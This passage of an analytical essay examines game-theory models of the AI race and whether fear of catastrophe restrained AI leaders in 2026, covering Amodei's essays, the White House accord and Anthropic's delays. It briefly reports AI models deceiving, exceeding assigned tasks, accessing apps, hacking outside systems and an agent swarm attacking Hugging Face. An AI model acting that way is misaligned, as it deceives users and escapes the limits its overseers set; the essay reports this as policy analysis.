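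The rules of the contest matter about as much as who leads. When a small advantage nearly decides the race, two cautious leaders create a risk of 27%, which is higher than the risk with one bold leader in the milder contest. Polborn shows that if the contest is decisive enough, everyone drops all restraint, however little they value winning compared with staying alive.

Complete recklessness is also a stable outcome in this model, whatever the leaders are like. Once everyone else has dropped all restraint, a careful company only lowers its own chance of winning and makes nobody safer. Replacing the boldest leader therefore makes a safer outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. And because every company ends up at the same level of restraint, observers can't tell from the companies' behaviour which leader is the boldest.

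A historical example from the same work shows that even a very cautious person may go ahead despite a risk of catastrophe. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity by igniting the ocean or the atmosphere. He later set a limit of about three chances in a million, and the project continued after calculations put the risk slightly lower. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy" because the physicists might have been using the wrong model of the explosion. Compton had almost no tolerance for this risk, so whether the project should have continued depended on the accuracy of the estimate.

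### How much of the danger comes from the contest?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure what competition adds. The model follows three companies through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, which makes later systems less dangerous. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys all three.

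Competition for the prize and an externality both make the companies go faster than they would under a common rule. The externality arises because each company counts only the damage to itself, which is a third of the damage its speed does to all three. Under a common rule, another month's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the cumulative risk by at least 0.25 percentage points. Ignoring the damage to the other two companies raises that minimum to 0.75 points, and competition for the prize raises it further, to about 8.3 points.

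| What each company responds to | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The prize, and only its own damage (racing) | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize, and everyone's damage | about 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed, and only its own damage | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule for all three | 69 months | 6% |

The gap between racing and the common rule is 69 percentage points. Removing the contest closes 63 of those points (91%) if it is removed first, but only 27 (39%) if the externality is removed first, because each force magnifies the other. The contest's average share of the gap across the two orders is 65%. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the contest's share is 69% when it is removed first and 20% when it is removed second, an average of about 44%.

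Gan assumed the main inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability research, as they do in that example. The model therefore offers an explanation for an assumed speed. If the risk from racing is below about 12%, no contest strength reproduces that speed, because the other incentives already make companies go faster. Median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%, though these aren't estimates of the danger during a full-speed takeoff.

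In the model, 65% is due to competition and the remaining 35% to the externality. None of it is due to bold leaders, because all three companies are assumed to have identical preferences.

### Can a high enough risk stop the race?

People often describe the AI race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by building, no matter what the other does, though both would prefer that neither built. A LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that a high enough risk of doom makes the race a *stag hunt*, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. The game changes at a 10% chance of doom for someone who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad.

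This switching point is the same as the acceptable risk threshold, so leaders' values help determine which game they are playing. For the person with a threshold of 4.8%, doom is 20 times as bad as winning is good. At a 10% risk, a leader with that threshold would join a pause that everyone else kept, but a leader with a threshold of 33% would break it. A pause can last without enforcement only if the risk is above every leader's threshold, so the most risk-tolerant leader can again block it.

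Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied a longer race in which two companies can speed up, slow down and respond to each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the companies are in danger whenever the more advanced one gets ahead of it. Suppose a company developing at full speed raises its own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, and safety research advances half as fast as AI can. If the danger is constant while AI is ahead of safety, their formulas give these results for two companies that start level with safety research:

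- Below a risk of 5% a year, the companies can't sustain a permanent agreement to keep pace with safety research, because either would gain by racing.
- Between 5% and 10%, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable. Both companies prefer the slower pace, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down.
- Above 10%, endless racing is no longer stable, because a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

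If safety research advances three-quarters as fast as AI can, the limits fall to 2.5% and 5%. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because companies give up less growth by waiting for it.

In this model, a catastrophe costs the companies only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the companies also counted wider losses, which could include a leader's own death. But if safety research is already far behind, the leading company may keep racing because waiting for it to catch up would take too long.

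*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that a worse catastrophe does not deter anyone. In its model, a catastrophe harms both competitors equally whichever of them causes it, so the harm cancels out when a company compares going first with going second. A company that expects its rival to deploy a dangerous system anyway therefore still has reason to try to win.

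The two models treat d in the formula for joining a race differently. Tan in effect assumes that d is close to zero, because the danger arrives whichever company goes first. Fudenberg and Koh allow a company's own speed to change the danger and its rival to slow down in response. Their result fits better when two or three companies are well ahead of everyone else and can watch each other, while Tan's fits better when a leader believes that somebody will certainly build the system soon.

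Beliefs about a rival's character can matter as much as the character itself. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper, models companies that would stop if their rivals did but fear that a rival might be a "crazy type" who never stops. Even when both companies are sensible, they race until disaster strikes if trust is low, and almost always stop if it is high. A leader with a reputation for recklessness could therefore keep a race going without being reckless, and a more trusted successor might end it.

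In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

Companies can trust each other more easily when they can see what their rivals are doing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a company that can hide its newest models long enough can build a lead before its rival reacts, which can make restraint collapse. But Armstrong and his colleagues found that information about rivals makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because teams in their model choose a safety level once and can't react to each other, so information helps a team cut its safety margin but doesn't help it cooperate.

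### Are more competitors worse?

The models also differ on whether adding companies makes the race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that more companies increase the danger, although one of them had earlier found the opposite.

| Model | Effect of more companies | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Usually more danger | A team suffers for its own carelessness only if it wins, and winning is less likely in a larger field |
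| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More danger | Companies share a fixed pool of resources and put more of it into speed |
| Gan | More danger in the cases calculated | Each company counts a smaller part of the damage and has more rivals to take the prize from |
| Polborn | Less danger beyond two companies | A small advantage is less likely to beat many rivals, but a catastrophe is just as fatal |

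In Gan's main version, the probability of catastrophe rises from 53% with two companies to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. In the milder contest from Polborn's example, which has one bold leader, the probability falls from 23% with two companies to 18% with five.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a careless loser can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner's AI is dangerous, so a team that is unlikely to win has little to fear from its own carelessness. Polborn assumes that any company can kill everyone, so each has as much to fear in a crowded race as in a small one. Polborn's assumption looks closer to the present industry, where several companies run powerful systems at the same time.

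But Polborn also assumes that one unknown limit applies to everyone, so ten companies at the same activity level are no more dangerous than one. If each company's system can fail in its own way, every newcomer adds a separate danger. Gan tested a version in which each company adds a fixed amount of danger. The incentive to race did not keep growing as companies joined, but the total risk still rose in every case as the number of companies went from one to five.

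### New leaders or new rules?

Gan comes closest to comparing the two remedies directly. If one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule and the other two remain free to choose, those two reduce the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. One very cautious leader therefore achieves 27% of what the common rule would, which is worthwhile but leaves most of the danger in place.

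A leader's restraint could spread further if rivals believed it would last. According to the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that if one company credibly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too. A cautious leader can announce such a policy, but competitors may doubt that it would survive a change of leader or a bad year, so the policy probably needs a binding rule behind it.

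Rules can also make the same leaders behave differently by shrinking the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) takes Armstrong's race between teams and adds a promise to give away part of any enormous profits. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 each pledge half of the prize, and each considers the other's donations 40% as bad as a disaster. Their feelings about each other don't change, but the pledge makes losing less bad, which lowers their effective enmity to 0.625. If neither knows how capable the teams are, the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 20%. However, a winner powerful enough to earn such profits might also be powerful enough to break the promise.

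A rule on speed would act more directly, but it has to bind every company. In Gan's model, companies that had only promised to go slowly would each gain by speeding up again, and a voluntary agreement that covers only safety audits, such as the White House accord of September 2026, would not slow them at all. Laws are easier to pass when the companies they would bind support them, so the character of leaders still matters to whether such a rule passes. A cautious leader in a race has a selfish reason to welcome a limit on all companies, because it removes the danger without letting a rival win, while a leader who likes the present odds has a reason to oppose it.

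Public support for regulation is therefore stronger evidence of caution than refusing to stop alone is of recklessness. It is still imperfect evidence, because an established company might support a rule to keep newcomers out.

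## Has the survival stake restrained AI leaders in practice?

In the autumn of 2026, several AI leaders said that the danger was growing and that the industry should slow down. Their next actions are a rough test of the three explanations. We would expect leaders who feared for their lives to have slowed down on their own as the danger grew, even to their own disadvantage. Those who felt trapped by competition would have offered to slow down only if their rivals did too, and those with a large appetite for risk would not have slowed down at all.

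### Why support for a joint slowdown is weak evidence

These predictions overlap more than they seem to. Suppose a leader values life without winning at 100 and death at 0. If every company races, the leader has an even chance of winning and a 20% risk of dying. A leader who slows down alone is sure to lose and lowers the risk only to 19%, because the rivals keep racing. If all the companies slow down, the risk falls to 10% and the odds of winning stay the same.

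| | Average value if winning is worth 105 | Average value if winning is worth 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps racing | 82 | 100 |
| The leader slows down alone | 81 | 81 |
| Everyone slows down | 92 | 112.5 |

Both leaders prefer a joint slowdown to racing, and racing to slowing down alone. The cautious leader would slow down alone if that cut the risk by more than two percentage points. The bold leader would gain nothing by slowing down alone, even if that removed the entire 20% risk.

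So both frightened and bold leaders could support a joint slowdown, and a frightened leader might still refuse to slow down alone. Sacrifices a company makes on its own are better evidence of fear, especially when they reduce a danger its own models create.

### Nine hours in September

Dario Amodei published his call to slow the growth of AI capabilities on 12 September 2026. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. He also thought that a swarm of agents as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could have done catastrophic damage.

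In 2023 he had seen little point in slowing down, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His wish for caution grew with the danger he saw, which is roughly what the survival stake predicts.

But most of Amodei's plan depended on others. Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, whatever its rivals did. Limits on the pace of development, however, would require coordination among companies in democratic countries, and after that an agreement with China. Amodei wrote that a coordinated approach would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

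Dario Amodei's rivals answered the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, who had signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause of at least six months, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening, Demis Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Altman went further than the other two by also promising to admit independent evaluators.

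The agreement was unusual, but the companies gave up little by making it. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out that they could, in principle, have slowed down at any time. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to do so without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their calls were a bid to capture the regulators or an "election-season psyop". Altman said that OpenAI could address safety without a new law or an antitrust exemption.

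The 1,386 employees who signed July's letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had already said that each company was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. Many of them had no company to lose, which suggests that the pressure is not just an excuse made by executives.

The timing of the September calls doesn't show what prompted them, because fear of the technology and fear of a crackdown would both have led executives to speak up that week. The Hugging Face attack had been public for almost two months, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had just alarmed the public, and members of Congress wanted to act before the November elections. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for several weeks, which would mean the concern was not entirely a response to the headlines.

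### The model OpenAI didn't release

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond its assigned tasks without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

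OpenAI's decision to cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that its leaders do not always put speed first. The company held back a model that was expected to be a major improvement, particularly in working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It also acted alone, with no promise that competitors would hold back their own models.

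But a company with no fear of extinction might also withhold a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions, to avoid angry customers and lawsuits. OpenAI also still had a strong model, since it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before.

The delay was short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer for an upgrade. OpenAI reported that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests. The episode shows that OpenAI's safety tests can stop a launch, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the company would accept a long delay.

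### The White House accord

The day after OpenAI's confirmation, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". The executives were Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that companies should set up for frontier models:

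1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

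The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord mentions that laws might eventually make sense, and Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal requirements or penalties. It also does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI, so it would not slow the companies in Gan's model of the race.

The audits could be useful if they reveal dangers that executives would rather not see. But the last layer relies on directors, and most of the OpenAI directors who confronted Altman in 2023 lost their seats. The signatures are also poor evidence of motive, because a leader who was frightened, trapped or reckless could sign a voluntary promise to run checks.

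Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. The same day, OpenAI launched products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

### What Anthropic did alone

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, went further than the first because Anthropic had already begun to act. The table separates Anthropic's own steps from those Amodei wants the law to impose on every company at or near the frontier. It draws on Parekh's (2026) summary of the essay in the newsletter post *AI*.

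| | What Anthropic did alone | What Amodei proposed for all frontier companies |
|---|---|---|
| Using a new frontier model to help build its successors | A 14-day wait | A wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen |
| Training and releasing models | Delayed training its next model from November to January at least, and paused general releases | No training or deployment above certain capability levels without matching gains in safety |
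| Outside checks | Evaluators with access like that of employees | The same, plus mandatory testing by the government or licensed testers who could block a model |

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei described the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called a six-week delay "very substantial". That is a fair description, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would use up nearly half its lead. The delay probably set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, since the staff spent the time on security work that the company would have needed to do eventually.

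The 14-day wait is less impressive. Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and likened Amodei's first proposal to slowing down to 50 km/h. After reading the second essay, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models separate humanity from the point of no return. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days.

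With waits of 60 to 90 days, the same calculation gives 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. So the wait he wants for everyone might provide enough time by his own standard, while the one Anthropic adopted alone would not. Both figures assume that all progress stops during each wait, but researchers could keep working with older models, so the actual time gained would be shorter.

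The longer waits also raise a problem about competition with China. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, and he puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Six waits of 60 to 90 days could use up all of it. Unless China also slowed down or export controls held it back, his two positions would eventually conflict.

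### Why not stop?

In the second essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely.

Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whether or not their rivals do the same. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have defended it.

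A selfish leader would agree with Häggström only if stopping lowered their own risk of death enough. Amodei founded Anthropic on the theory that a careful company makes the whole industry safer. If he still believes this, he would expect stopping to raise the risk, so his refusal doesn't prove that he doesn't fear death. Any leader who believes their company is safer than its rivals can reach the same conclusion, so this fear can easily fail to restrain them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and that its safety standards are "woefully inadequate", even if it encourages others to copy them.

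### Reputation, regulation and commercial advantage

The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks his commercial ambitions come first. He wrote in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and Anthropic listed its shares two months later. The listing raised money for a company that was telling investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", although going public isn't dangerous in itself.

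Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. A rule requiring every company to adopt Anthropic's existing practices would burden its competitors more than Anthropic. Karpf thinks Anthropic is currently winning the race, and a joint slowdown could help it stay ahead. He also doubts the evaluators, because if they earn a fifth of what the employees around them do, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are supposed to check.

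Amodei's second essay answers part of this. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, as Mowshowitz points out, and he opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. Testers who could block training inside a company would have far more power than the evaluators Anthropic invited in. These proposals would bind Anthropic too and are hard to describe as self-regulation. But Anthropic would still have a head start in complying, and evaluators would still earn much less than they could at the AI companies.

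The threat of regulation is a strong rival explanation for the September calls. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. Senator Bernie Sanders, for example, wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Sacks's suspicion of an election stunt looks weaker now, because Anthropic announced its most expensive steps almost four weeks after the election. But the threat of regulation continued after the election, so a wish to influence the new rules could also explain the November steps.

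Reputation matters particularly to Anthropic, which recruits people who care about safety. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the company announced the delay amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, to $98.85. At that price, a co-founder with 240 million shares was about $1.8 billion richer on paper than at the previous close. Other news may have contributed, and Amodei couldn't have counted on the rise, but an announcement that made him richer is weak evidence that he accepts losses for safety.

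Liability explains Anthropic's pause in general releases better than its delay in training. Anthropic paused releases until it could improve its systems for detecting misuse, and a company that releases a model criminals can easily misuse might face lawsuits. But customers don't see when a company starts to train a model, no law required Anthropic to delay training, and Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision.

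### How well do the predictions fit?

The prediction that AI leaders won't slow down at all is wrong for Anthropic and OpenAI, which both held something back without waiting for their rivals. The prediction fits 2025 better. Musk released Grok 4 that July without a safety report, and Zuckerberg worried more about being late than about overspending. Risk tolerance could still explain why the later restraint was so limited, since even a bold leader would make concessions that give up little.

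Competition best explains the size of the concessions. Anthropic waits 14 days when acting alone but asks for up to 90 if every company has to wait. The leading companies' earlier retreat from promises to pause on their own is also consistent with this. But competition doesn't explain why Anthropic delayed its next model at all, when a rival could use those six weeks to catch up.

That delay is the hardest act to explain without some concern about catastrophe. Reputation and the hope of influencing regulation might explain it, but a company could have pursued both while giving up less. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence of such concern, because ordinary product standards would also have justified it.

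The strongest evidence that the survival stake has not restrained AI leaders is what they did before the public was watching. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Fear of death should restrain leaders even without pressure from reporters or elections. The executives may not have believed the warnings, which would make them like Ben, the hypothetical leader who is too confident to feel any danger. Musk called for a pause in March 2023 but started xAI the same month. Amodei had put the risk at 10 to 25% before 2026, but he did not call for a slowdown until the danger seemed close.

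Even the training delay doesn't show that Amodei feared for his own life, because someone who cared only about other people would have had the same reason to wait. In the September essay, he mentions his own mortality as a reason to want AI's benefits soon. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.
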